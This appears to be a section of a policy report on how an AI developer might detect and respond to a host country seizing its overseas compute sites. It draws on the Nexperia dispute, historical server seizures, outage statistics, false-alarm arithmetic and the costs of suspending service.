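The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which is headquartered in the Netherlands and makes basic chips for cars and other products. In late September 2025 the Dutch government, citing national security, invoked a Cold War-era law to take effective control of Nexperia. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and on 4 October China banned exports of some parts made at Nexperia's Chinese unit. Each side could then tell staff that the other had carried out the takeover.

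Caixin Global's *Nexperia China vows stability as Dutch freeze sparks global supply concerns* (2025) records an unconfirmed rumor from 16 October that Nexperia's Dutch headquarters would stop paying Chinese staff and revoke their access to internal systems. Two days later the Chinese unit told employees on WeChat to follow its own instructions. They could refuse any outside instruction that its legal representative had not authorized, "even if transmitted via Outlook, Teams, etc", as quoted in The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. On 19 October headquarters said that Chinese staff still had their access and their pay, according to a Reuters report cited by Digitimes. Both sides agreed that salaries were continuing, so the rumor was wrong about pay at the time, but what it said about access came true the following March.

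Employees in China now had orders from two groups of managers, each claiming lawful authority. Two honest colleagues could have given opposite answers about who was in charge.

In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), dated 14 November, headquarters accused its Chinese units of misappropriating their corporate seals, opening unauthorized bank accounts, and sending customers and employees letters containing false information. (Chinese companies stamp documents with these seals to make them binding, so whoever holds the seals can act for the company.) On 27 November headquarters said in an open letter that its Chinese units had not answered repeated attempts at dialogue. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese parent, replied the next day that the Dutch side was conspiring to strip it of control permanently, according to The Star's *Nexperia's Chinese parent says company's Dutch unit seeking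 to permanently strip its* (2025).

Both sides contributed to the breakdown of remote access. Nexperia (2026) says that from the last quarter of 2025 the Chinese managers had people use new email addresses and an unapproved collaboration platform, remove hard disks from company laptops, and move more than 100 computers and other devices to a different network. Headquarters could probably have found much of this in its own device records, without asking any employee to take sides.

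Nexperia's Chinese unit said that headquarters disabled the office accounts of all staff in China at 7:02 p.m. on 3 March 2026, locking them out of email and of SAP, the software that many manufacturers use to manage orders. Headquarters acknowledged "protective IT measures" but denied locking any manufacturing system. It summarized the Chinese unit's statement of 6 March as saying that the unit could no longer communicate or resume production. Yet Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* describes a notice to clients from the same day in which the unit said it had restored most operations. Anyone who relied on one side's summary of the other would have misjudged the state of the plant.

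The order of events matters too. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* (February 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal wrote that the rift between the Chinese divisions and the others developed after the court imposed its own measures in October 2025. Similarly, if an AI developer suspended a site by mistake, the suspension might turn local staff against the developer, and their hostility would then look like confirmation of a takeover.

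The two sides have not reconciled. In late October 2026 Nexperia said it had received no substantive answer to its requests for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). In early November it sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the business, with fines of up to €300 million in total. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia said the Chinese subsidiaries were in effect separate and under Wingtech's control.

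Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), the company also warned that anyone who helps violate Chinese court orders in the case may be liable under Chinese law. An employee in China now has to consider that risk before carrying out an instruction from headquarters, or perhaps even before answering its questions.

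### Check-ins, duress codes and separate routes

A scheduled check-in is a call or message at agreed times, such as every six hours. People miss check-ins because they oversleep, swap shifts or lose their phones, so when one doesn't come, the developer calls the person, then a second contact, and worries only if neither answers. A captor can also let the check-ins continue, so a message that arrives on time is only weak evidence that the site is secure.

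Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee misses 2% of check-ins on ordinary days and 70% on the first day of a takeover. One missed check-in then has a likelihood ratio of 35 in favor of a takeover. During a national internet and phone blackout, the same employee might miss 95% of check-ins without a takeover and 98% with one, for a ratio of about 1.03. Silence from ten employees is then hardly stronger evidence than silence from one, because the blackout has cut them all off.

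The developer can instead contact other people in the same city, such as a hotel reception or another company's office. If they answer and nobody from the site does, the blackout is no longer a good explanation for the site's silence. A satellite phone would get around the blackout, but carrying one in a crisis could get an employee arrested.

A duress code is a harmless-sounding phrase that tells the listener the speaker is under threat. Some burglar alarms use a second PIN in the same way, which appears to switch the alarm off but also calls for help. Frightened staff may forget the phrase or decide that using it is too dangerous, and a captor may have learned it from one of their former colleagues. Alternatively, staff can say a safe word in every normal call, so that its absence is the warning. People will sometimes leave it out by accident. If they did so in one of every 100 calls, a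 developer receiving three calls a day would get a false warning about once a month.

After enough false warnings, the people receiving the calls may start to ignore the warnings. In 1942 German forces in the occupied Netherlands captured a radio operator who worked for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), and made him keep transmitting. He left out his security check, as he had been trained to do if captured. SOE staff in London kept trusting the messages and sent dozens more agents, whom the Germans captured. A duress code is useful only if the developer has decided beforehand what it will do on hearing the code, including how to finish the call without revealing that it has understood.

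Calling several people by separate routes guards against one person's error or fear, but only if their accounts are independent. Colleagues may all be repeating their manager's briefing, or sitting in the same room with an official. Nearly identical wording suggests a script, though staff also copy honest company statements. At Nexperia, the Chinese unit told its staff they could disregard company email and chat, and headquarters later shut both off. A developer therefore also needs private phone numbers, collected in advance from people who agree to share them, and a question that only the real person can answer, since AI can now imitate a familiar voice.

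### Expatriate, local and third-party staff

| Source | Well placed to report | Host's hold over them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expatriates | Access refused, changes to machines they know | Detention, exit bans, visas | Few local contacts, and likely to leave early in a crisis |
| Developer's local employees | Legal orders, which agency has come | Home, family, prosecution | Fear, or sympathy with the host |
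| Operator's staff | New guards, orders to the operator, power and cooling | Wages and management as well as the law | Instructions from their employer |
| Outside contractors | New equipment, unplanned repairs | The next contract, and the law | Short visits, so little sense of what is normal |

Expatriates are probably the best single source on whether the host still honors the agreement, because their own access is part of it. But they may miss a court notice in the local newspaper that a local colleague would spot. When embassies advise foreigners to leave, the developer loses its expatriates just as it needs them most, so it should prepare a local contact well before then.

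Reports from contractors need particular care. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that short-term local contractors often swap servers in data centers shared by several companies. They argue that a technician with regular access could get past door cards, cameras and access logs to plant a device or replace a part. A contractor who reports an opened server may therefore be a useful witness or the person who opened it. The developer can ask for the work order and check it with whoever issued it.

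### What the developer owes local employees

Having worked for the foreign side can be dangerous, as the arrests at Baltika show. In November 2023 the authorities arrested the company's president, Denis Sherstennikov, and a vice president, Anton Rogachevsky, on suspicion of fraud. Investigators alleged that executives had damaged Baltika by acting in Carlsberg's interests even before the decree, according to Meduza's *Two Baltika beer executives arrested on suspicion of transferring Russian brands* (2023). Carlsberg called the allegations fake and said it was "heartbroken", according to The Drinks Business' *Russian Carlsberg staff arrested*.

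The arrests came the month after Carlsberg ended Baltika's licences to make and sell its brands, with a run-off period until April 2024. Nothing public shows that ending the licences led to the arrests, and the alleged offenses predated the termination. But work that was routine under the old management had become grounds for arrest under the new management. An engineer who helped a developer install tamper switches could face a similar charge.

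An employee is in more direct danger if a revocation visibly follows from their report. If an engineer calls at 2:10 p.m. and the keys stop working at 2:20, the host can check its phone records and find out who called. A developer can reduce this risk by announcing in advance that keys lapse after certain machine events, such as a failed attestation or a set number of hours without contact. If one of those events has happened, the developer can truthfully cite it without mentioning the employee.

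If the report is the only evidence, the developer might wait and refuse the next routine renewal, so that the refusal looks less like a response to the call. If permissions last four hours, this gives a captor an average of two more hours to work on the machines. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how fast the captor could extract the weights, and the developer should decide this before any call comes. The developer could also invent a technical fault as cover. That may protect the employee once, but if the host sees through it, the host will distrust every later explanation and start looking for an informant anyway.

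A host also has less to gain by threatening a technician if it knows that nobody on site can release keys or delay a revocation. This protection is limited, because a host can still threaten local staff to influence the company, as agents did in Moscow when they pressured local executives to get their companies to change a decision. The developer therefore needs a rule for what it will do if a host threatens one of its local staff, and those staff need to have seen and accepted it. Without a rule, the developer will have 24 hours to choose between protecting the model and protecting a colleague's freedom.

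Before they take the job, staff should know what the developer might ask them to report, and they should be able to refuse without losing the job. The developer shouldn't ask anyone to break a gag order. It can pay for a lawyer who doesn't also represent the operator, keep paying wages during a suspension, and arrange a way out of the country for staff who want it. It should keep staff names in as few records as possible, and in none that the site's own systems can read.

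An AI developer can withhold keys from the servers while leaving staff email and payroll running, as long as those accounts can't be used to reach the weights. Nexperia's lockout in March, by contrast, covered every office account in China. It singled nobody out, but it also closed the official channel through which a sympathetic employee could have written to headquarters.

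## How common are outages and seizures, and what did past cases look like?

A developer needs a starting estimate of the probability of a takeover before it can update that estimate with a likelihood ratio. The starting estimate depends on how often sites go silent for ordinary reasons and how often hosts seize them. Surveys and engineering reports give decent figures for ordinary failures, but there is very little data on seizures.

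### Outages of whole buildings

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, surveys their operators every year. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report that 47% of operators had an "impactful" outage in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. These figures include outages that the operators themselves rated negligible. Only 10% of those with an outage called their worst one serious or severe, so about one operator in 20 had an outage that bad in three years, or roughly 1.6% a year.

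If outages of every grade happen independently and at a steady rate, 47% over three years works out to about 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The survey asked about organizations, some of which run many sites, so the rate for a single building is probably lower.

Power was the main cause of 56% of operators' most recent impactful outages, though only 85 operators answered that question. Uptime expects a data center to have its own backup, so it doesn't count the grid as a cause, and most of these outages were failures of the backup. In a separate Uptime survey, 39% of respondents named the battery system as a common cause of power-related outages, 34% named the switch that moves the load from the grid to the generators, and 28% named the generators. Losing power despite having backup generators is the most common kind of bad outage, though it may look suspicious from abroad.

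Among operators that had an outage, 89% said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. An operator that truthfully reports an outage therefore often has a mistake to hide, which may be why its explanation is vague or keeps changing.

Most outages are short enough that a developer could wait them out. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk) collected 122 publicly reported outages from 2025, and 55% ended within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year running, partly because damage to fiber and undersea cables occurred at more than twice its long-term average rate. Uptime Institute, which publishes the analysis, rates the accuracy of public reports as poor, and these reports overrepresent big failures at well-known companies.

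Little of this evidence comes from AI sites. Donnellan and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how often or why dedicated AI data centers fail, and that some builders put them up quickly with little backup. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), 11% of operators reported an outage that affected AI training or inference, but many of the others may not have been running AI at all.

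Cloud services can also fail while their buildings are fine. In 2025 a configuration error disrupted Microsoft's Azure worldwide, and a defect in the software that manages internet names for an Amazon database disrupted thousands of companies for hours. Uptime expects 10 to 20 serious or severe high-profile outages a year worldwide across all kinds of IT, so its figure doesn't give a rate for one cloud region. Peacetime averages would also be a poor guide to the Gulf after the strikes on Amazon's data centers there.

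Undersea cables break roughly 150 to 200 times a year worldwide, mostly because of anchors and fishing. The Red Sea carries much of the traffic between the Gulf and Europe. Several cables there failed in early 2024, and cuts near Jeddah in September 2025 slowed connections in the UAE and delayed some Azure traffic. Carriers rerouted most of the affected traffic. An undersea cut therefore better explains a slow Gulf site than an unreachable one, unless the site depends on a single cable.

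### Failures inside GPU clusters

Single machines fail far more often than buildings do. The standard example is Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for a later Meta job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the Korean software company Lablup, gives newer figures for a much smaller cluster.

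| Cluster | Failures recorded | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job, about 32,000 GPUs | 678 | 2.3 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 |

The Llama 3 rate assumes eight GPUs per server. The studies also define failures differently, so the gap between Meta's and Lablup's rates may not mean much.

For a developer watching from abroad, the causes of interruptions are more useful than the totals. In the later Meta job, faulty GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23% of interruptions. Maintenance caused 42 interruptions and system reboots caused 38, together 12% of the total, and either could look like somebody working on a machine without permission. Only seven interruptions remained unexplained, but Meta had full access to its own hardware. When its engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures,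 their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A developer that rents machines through a foreign operator would probably be left with many more unexplained interruptions.

The number of failures may also rise faster than the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Scaling up their rate for 32,000 GPUs in proportion would give only about 29 a day.

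Two of Lablup's 17 failures were unreachable machines. At that rate, a cluster of 504 GPUs would lose contact with a machine about 13 times a year. Failures were also concentrated, with three of the 63 servers accounting for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. The developer has less reason for suspicion if one of those three goes silent than if a server that has never failed before does.

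The loss of a whole cluster is rarer, but it happens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a November account of training a large model on rented machines, mentions "several power events" that made the entire fleet unusable. Servers also crashed and became unreachable without warning. The report attributes most of these failures to power faults, which the provider quickly fixed. It gives no counts, but it shows that a developer can lose the use of its entire fleet more than once without a takeover.

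### Why expropriation data fit poorly

The nearest thing to a record of takeovers is research on expropriation, in which a state takes a foreign investor's property. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted roughly 1,500 firms in developing countries that governments forced out of foreign ownership between 1960 and 1976. Such takings had become rare by the late 1980s, according to later counts. Expropriation seems to come in waves, so a long-run average may overstate the risk in calm decades and understate it in bad ones.

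These counts also leave out covert access and cases where someone copies data but leaves the owner in control. Russia's decree over Baltika would qualify as a seizure of a foreign business, at least in a broad count. If a police officer copied a disk overnight and left the building in its owner's hands, that would not be counted, although the copied disk could be the greater loss for an AI developer.

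Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* explains why AI facilities could be more exposed to seizure than the average investment. They can't be moved, and they need permits, water and a grid connection, any of which the state can withdraw instead of sending soldiers. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm that represents investors in such disputes, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, and it gives no yearly rate of seizures. Its proposed remedy, a claim under an investment treaty, usually ends in money, which can't undo the copying of a model's weights.

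The lack of recorded seizures at AI facilities doesn't establish how rare they are. If N facility-years have passed without a seizure, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate at about 3/N. After 20 facility-years, that limit is 15%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 facility-years, such as 30 sites for ten years, and would cover only seizures that somebody noticed. A developer that uses a figure like 1% is making a judgment about its host, and should test how much its conclusions change with other figures.

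### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a site loses contact 12 times a year for ordinary reasons and has a 1% yearly chance of a takeover. The developer has an excellent test, which catches 99% of takeovers and wrongly flags only 1% of outages. In an average year it produces:

- 12 × 1% = 0.12 false alarms
- 1% × 99% = 0.0099 true alarms, or about 0.01

Over a century, the test raises 12 false alarms and one true one, so about one alarm in 13 is true. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. The test flags 99% of takeovers and 1% of ordinary losses of contact, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a takeover by 99, from 1 to 1,200 to about 1 to 12.

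The alarm raises the estimated chance of a takeover from less than 0.1% to nearly 8%, but a false alarm is still much more likely. In the table, we change one assumption at a time.

| Change | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.0099 | 8% |
| Test catches 99.9% of takeovers | 0.12 | 0.0100 | 8% |
| Test wrongly flags 0.1% of outages | 0.012 | 0.0099 | 45% |
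| Yearly chance of a takeover is 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.00099 | 0.8% |
| Yearly chance of a takeover is 10% | 0.12 | 0.099 | 45% |
| One ordinary loss of contact a year | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 50% |

Making the test more sensitive barely helps, because it already catches nearly every takeover, but cutting false flags by a factor of ten helps a great deal. Applying a second, equally good test to the same events would raise the share of alarms that are real takeovers to 89% if the two tests' errors were independent. Often they won't be independent, because a single fire can set off several tests at once.

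The result also depends on what the developer counts as a loss of contact. Twelve losses a year is about right for single machines in a cluster like Lablup's. The Uptime figures suggest a rate closer to 0.2 a year for outages of a whole building. If the developer tested only those outages and the other assumptions held, more than 80% of alarms would be true. Those assumptions might not hold, because a test is more likely to misfire in a bad outage than in a brief one. Testing only whole-building outages would also miss a captor who needs only a short interruption, like the 19-second gap at jabber.ru.

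### DigitalOne, June 2011

People who ran ordinary servers have had to judge whether an outage was a seizure without any statistics. Their cases come from police work, where officers mostly wanted evidence about someone's activities and didn't want to run the service. These cases illustrate how the operator of an AI facility might learn of a seizure, but they don't indicate how often a state would seize such a facility.

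At 1:15 a.m. on 21 June 2011, FBI agents raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, and took three enclosures of servers used by DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company. *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (Kopytoff, 2011) gives the company's account. DigitalOne had nobody on site, and its chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, first thought the problem was a technical glitch. About three hours after the raid began, the building's operator told the company what had happened and gave it an agent's name and a phone number.

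Three hours is a good result for an owner with no sensors or staff there, but it depended entirely on an operator that was willing and free to talk. DigitalOne's customers did worse. The blog publisher Curbed noticed at about 3 a.m. that its sites were down, and DigitalOne at first declined to tell it why. The founder of Instapaper, an app for saving articles, had still heard nothing from DigitalOne or the FBI when he spoke to Kopytoff that day. The raid had also taken down DigitalOne's website and support system, where customers would normally have asked for information.

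Ostroumow said the FBI was interested in one client but took servers belonging to tens of clients, perhaps because the agents thought each enclosure was a single server. He told one customer he couldn't check whether its server had been taken. The sites of at least 120 companies were still offline 35 hours after the raid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). The bookmarking site Pinboard kept running on a backup server.

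Even the purpose of the raid remained unclear. The Next Web's *The F.B.I. confiscated an Instapaper server in an unrelated raid* (2011) repeated a report that it was part of the hunt for the hacking group Lulz Security. MuckRock's *Instapaper raid*, a published records request, instead links it to Operation Trident Tribunal, in which the FBI said it had seized 22 servers in the United States and 25 abroad. If police took an AI developer's machines while looking for a neighbor's, the state would still hold the encrypted weights, so the motive might matter less to the developer than the result.

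### Italy, 2004 and 2005

The Italian collective Autistici/Inventati ran email and websites for activists. On 15 June 2004, police investigating one of its mailboxes went to Aruba, the company that hosted its server. Staff there unplugged the server and let the police copy its contents and encryption keys, as Statewatch's *Italy* describes. When the collective asked about the downtime, Aruba falsely blamed "a technical fault with the cabinet's electrical outlet" (Autistici/Inventati, *+KAOS*, 2017).

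The server came back, and its owners had no reason to doubt an explanation that fits the most common kind of outage. They learned the truth by chance 371 days later, from a footnote in court papers about the mailbox. They then took the server away, wiped it, and spread their data over machines in several countries. They never established how much the police had read. EDRi's *Police backdoor discovered in Italian alternative server* reports that the police installed interception tools that could reach the traffic of more than 30,000 people, but that there was no proof the police had collected data unrelated to the investigation. Aruba said it had only complied with Italian criminal law.

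That discovery changed how other owners interpreted odd evidence. Six days later, members of a Linux users' group in Florence went to a Milan data center to collect their server and found its lid half open and scratched. A cable and the screws that held the disks were missing. The logs showed no unplanned shutdown, although nobody could have removed the disks while the machine was running. The host denied touching it. *Another Italian community server violated?* (Glorioso, 2005) reports that the group decided an intruder could have erased the log entries and treated the server as compromised. A sensor on the lid might at least have recorded the date it was opened.

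A hosting company's claim that it is legally barred from commenting can also mislead. In October 2004 the news network Indymedia lost two servers at the hosting company Rackspace, which said a court had forbidden it to comment. A day later, Indymedia's *IMC Statement on Server Seizures* (2004) quoted an administrator who didn't know whether Rackspace was under a gag order. According to EFF's *Independent Media Center*, the unsealed court papers contained no gag order, only a statement that nobody had to notify other parties. Rackspace later explained that it had handed over copies of whole drives because it couldn't find the requested files before the FBI's deadline.

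### Thomas White's Tor servers, December 2014

Tor is a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. Thomas White ran a large group of relays in the Netherlands and, unlike the owners in the earlier cases, he had sensors. One night in December 2014 he lost control of all his servers at one provider and found his account suspended. The last sensor readings showed that somebody had opened the chassis and plugged in an unknown USB device 30 to 60 seconds before the connection broke.

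In *Warning*, posted that night under the name CthulhuSec, White told Tor users that the pattern resembled a police seizure of running servers. He had been raided before. The Tor Project had also warned a few days earlier that somebody might try to seize important servers, according to Techdirt's *Vague Warnings Of Pending Tor Attack, While Exit Nodes Are Being Seized*. White asked people to avoid his services and to distrust them if they came back without a signed message from him. He said he was under no gag order and that readers could draw their own conclusions if he posted no update within 48 hours. He also had the relays blacklisted very quickly through a private contact, as a precaution.

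White had access again within a day. In a follow-up to *Warning*, signed about 21 hours after the first message, he said he was satisfied that there had been no seizure. One of the two companies, i3D, said the USB device was a KVM, a console that lets technicians operate a server's keyboard and screen. But the company White rented from said there had been no USB device in the machine. Somebody suggested that a KVM might show up as a USB device, which would reconcile the two statements, and White called this a theory. He could no longer find the chassis alert in the logs, and some bandwidth records had disappeared. He kept the relays offline for the time being.

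This was probably a false alarm. A technician who opened a case, connected a console and interrupted the network would explain most of what White saw. But the return of access is weaker evidence than he thought, because Autistici/Inventati's server came back too. White himself noted that Dutch law can forbid a company from telling its customers about a raid. The logs might be missing because of an ordinary fault, but they could have settled the question. Sending sensor readings to the developer in real time and storing a copy abroad would have preserved those records.

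### Two French relays, May 2017

French police seized a server with two Tor relays, kitten1 and kitten2, at 11 a.m. on 14 May 2017. About 25 hours later, their operator, aeris, wrote *Kitten1 and kitten2 compromised (guard/hs/fallback directory)* (2017), asking the Tor Project to revoke the relays immediately. The relays' private keys were on an encrypted disk and "may be protected", but nobody outside the police could confirm that.

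Tor keeps its list of relays on several independently run servers called directory authorities, and a relay stays on the list as long as most of them accept it. Dingledine (2017), one of Tor's founders, replied to the revocation request that evening, saying he had already revoked both relays on the authority he ran. He said the other authorities would follow "when they update and/or notice". The request was correct and nobody disputed it, yet half a day later the revocation was still incomplete. An AI developer with key servers in several countries could have the same problem if each server needs a separate instruction.

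White had sensors and raised the alarm the same night, but he was probably wrong. The French operator took a day to raise the alarm about a confirmed seizure. The messages don't show how the operator learned of the seizure or whether the police ever read the keys.

The relays were seized because of a malware infection unrelated to their owner. Five days after the request, aeris explained that WannaCry had infected a large French company on 12 May. The malware used Tor to contact its controllers, so infected machines connected to ordinary relays. The company's administrator reported every unfamiliar address in the outgoing traffic to the police, who seized servers at two big French hosting companies on 13 and 14 May. By the second day, the chance of losing a French relay was far above any yearly average, and an operator who had heard about the first seizures could have prepared for the next.

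## What do false alarms and late detection cost?

If most alarms are false, the developer needs to know how much it would lose by acting on a false one and by ignoring a true one. The losses from a mistaken suspension grow at a roughly steady rate while the site stays off, but a takeover may do little damage for days and then a great deal at once, when somebody copies the weights in readable form.

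### Idle hardware

Suppose a suspension stops 100,000 accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run large models. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour they cost $7.2 million a day whether or not they do any work. That rent is low for new hardware. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives median posted prices for early November 2026, from which the daily cost follows:

| NVIDIA chip | Terms | Price per chip-hour | 100,000 idle chips for a day |
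|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Reserved | $3.26 | $7.8 million |
| H100 | On demand | $3.92 | $9.4 million |
| H200 | On demand | $4.61 | $11.1 million |
| B300 | Reserved | $5.02 | $12.0 million |
| B200 | On demand | $7.99 | $19.2 million |
| B300 | On demand | $9.32 | $22.4 million |

A developer that rents a whole site would commit for years, so the reserved prices are the better guide to what it would pay. The index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, which may be even cheaper.

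Rent is only a rough measure of the damage, because the developer pays it anyway. The added cost of a false alarm is the lost sales minus the electricity saved. If the site draws an assumed 200 megawatts at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving is at most about $290,000 a day. The lost sales may be worth less than the rent. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and the prices customers pay for AI output moved in opposite directions this year, and that the industry spends more on providing AI than it earns from it. A developer with spare machines elsewhere could also keep many of its customers. Renting replacements may have become easier too, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

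These figures assume that the suspension itself stopped the machines. If a cut cable has already taken the site offline, refusing to renew its keys costs almost nothing until the cable works again. False alarms are expensive at sites that are still serving customers, for example when the developer reacts to an unfamiliar firmware version or a worrying phone call.

How long each false alarm keeps the site off matters more than how often false alarms happen. A test that produces 0.12 false alarms a year, like the one in the earlier example, costs about $860,000 a year in idle hardware if each alarm stops the site for a day, and about $26 million a year if each stops it for 30 days.

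### Getting the site running again

After a suspension, each server has to pass attestation again and reload the weights. A site with 100,000 accelerators, eight per server, has 12,500 servers. If the developer's verifier handles ten checks a second, checking every server takes about 21 minutes. A server that reads 2 terabytes of encrypted weights from its own disks at 10 gigabytes per second needs a little over three minutes. At these assumed speeds, most of the site could be working again within an hour.

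Servers that fail the check take longer to return to service. If 1% fail for harmless reasons, technicians must inspect 125 machines. Five technicians, each spending an hour per machine, would need 25 hours. This hardly matters if the other 99% can start in the meantime, but if every machine had to pass before any could run, an hour's delay would become more than a day's.

If the keys are permanently destroyed, sending a new 2-terabyte copy of the weights takes only about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The delay is much longer if the developer wants its own engineers to inspect the hardware first. If their visas and flights take five days, the wait costs $36 million for 100,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour.

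### Customers, contracts and public services

Cloud contracts usually compensate customers for downtime with credits. Amazon's standard terms for rented servers have long offered a credit of 10% of the month's bill if availability falls below 99.99%, 30% below 99%, and 100% below 95%. One day offline in a 30-day month leaves availability at 96.7%, so a customer on those terms would get a 30% credit. If the outage lasted more than 36 hours, the credit would cover the whole bill.

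Suppliers normally exempt themselves from paying for downtime caused by events beyond their control, such as a war or a grid failure. A developer that refused keys on suspicion of a takeover would struggle to claim that exemption, because it caused the downtime itself. It would need a clause allowing it to suspend service for security reasons, and customers who run public services may not accept a broad one. The host may also have a claim if the developer promised to keep the site busy or to share revenue.

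Nobody seems to have measured what happens to patients when a hospital loses a hosted AI model, so the evidence comes from bigger computer failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at 759 of the roughly 2,200 American hospitals whose networks they could scan. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. They estimated that deaths among Medicare patients already in the hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100.

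Losing one AI model should harm a hospital much less than a ransomware attack, which can take out its records, laboratory results and scheduling together. The harm depends on what the staff can do without the model. Doctors who use it to draft notes can type them themselves. A department that uses it to decide which scans a radiologist reads first has to go back to reading them in order of arrival, so a patient with a brain bleed may wait longer.

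The developer can reduce the harm a suspension does to customers by arranging a second site in advance for the most important ones, although laws that keep health data in the country may rule that out. It could also leave an older, less valuable model running for hospitals and emergency services when it suspends the newest one. A captor could then steal the older model, but the developer might accept that risk to suspend the newest one sooner.

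### When people stop trusting the alarm

False alarms also weaken the response to the next alarm. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because bedside monitors sound constantly and researchers can check each alarm against the patient's condition.

Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units with 77 beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they examined, 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to alarms. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

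Staff may also switch alarms off. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reviewed 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died. In 36 of the incidents, somebody had wrongly turned an alarm off. The figures show that switching off alarms can kill patients, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because hospitals report such incidents voluntarily.

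In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. Most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. In the earlier example, about one alarm in 13 came from a real takeover. If a developer's staff behaved like the people in the experiment, they would act on only about 8% of alarms, so a test that detects 99% of takeovers would lead to action in only about 8% of takeovers.

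The numbers from nursing won't carry over directly, because nurses hear hundreds of alarms in a shift and a developer's security team might see one serious alarm a year. A rare alarm that cuts off service to paying customers probably creates a different pressure. After two cable faults have each shut down a hospital system, a sales manager may ask for keys that last 30 days rather than four hours. If the engineers agree, a captor who cuts the cable can run the model for up to a month, even though nobody described the change as disabling the alarm.

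After minor failures, it helps to refuse keys to single servers and leave the rest of the site running. Staff who rarely have to consider suspending the whole site are more likely to take the question seriously when it comes up.

### The fear of a foreign off-switch

A mistaken suspension also shows the host country that a foreign company can stop services its government relies on. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) defines AI coercion as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. It cites Elon Musk's ability to shape the fighting in Ukraine by switching Starlink satellite coverage on or off. It also predicts that governments will press AI companies based in their countries to serve foreign policy. A developer may hold keys only to protect its weights, but the host cannot verify that the developer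 will never use the keys for anything else.

Such cut-offs have happened with ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara had broken no Indian law, and it went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week later. An Indian official planning a national AI service would have reason to consider the risk of a similar suspension.

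American companies run a large share of the world's data centers, so the worry is widespread. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that US companies operated 18% of a sample of 775 projects outside the United States, but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56%. These are rough estimates from public information through 2024. They include planned sites, and more than half of the projects had no identified operator. The paper suggests that Washington could regulate chips already abroad through these operators, which is the danger for an importing country.

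Cloud companies have tried to answer such fears with promises. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that Microsoft and Amazon have committed to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. The researchers see this as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American law. Microsoft also lets some customers keep the encryption keys to their data outside its cloud and withdraw Microsoft's access at any time. That protects the customer's data but doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running.

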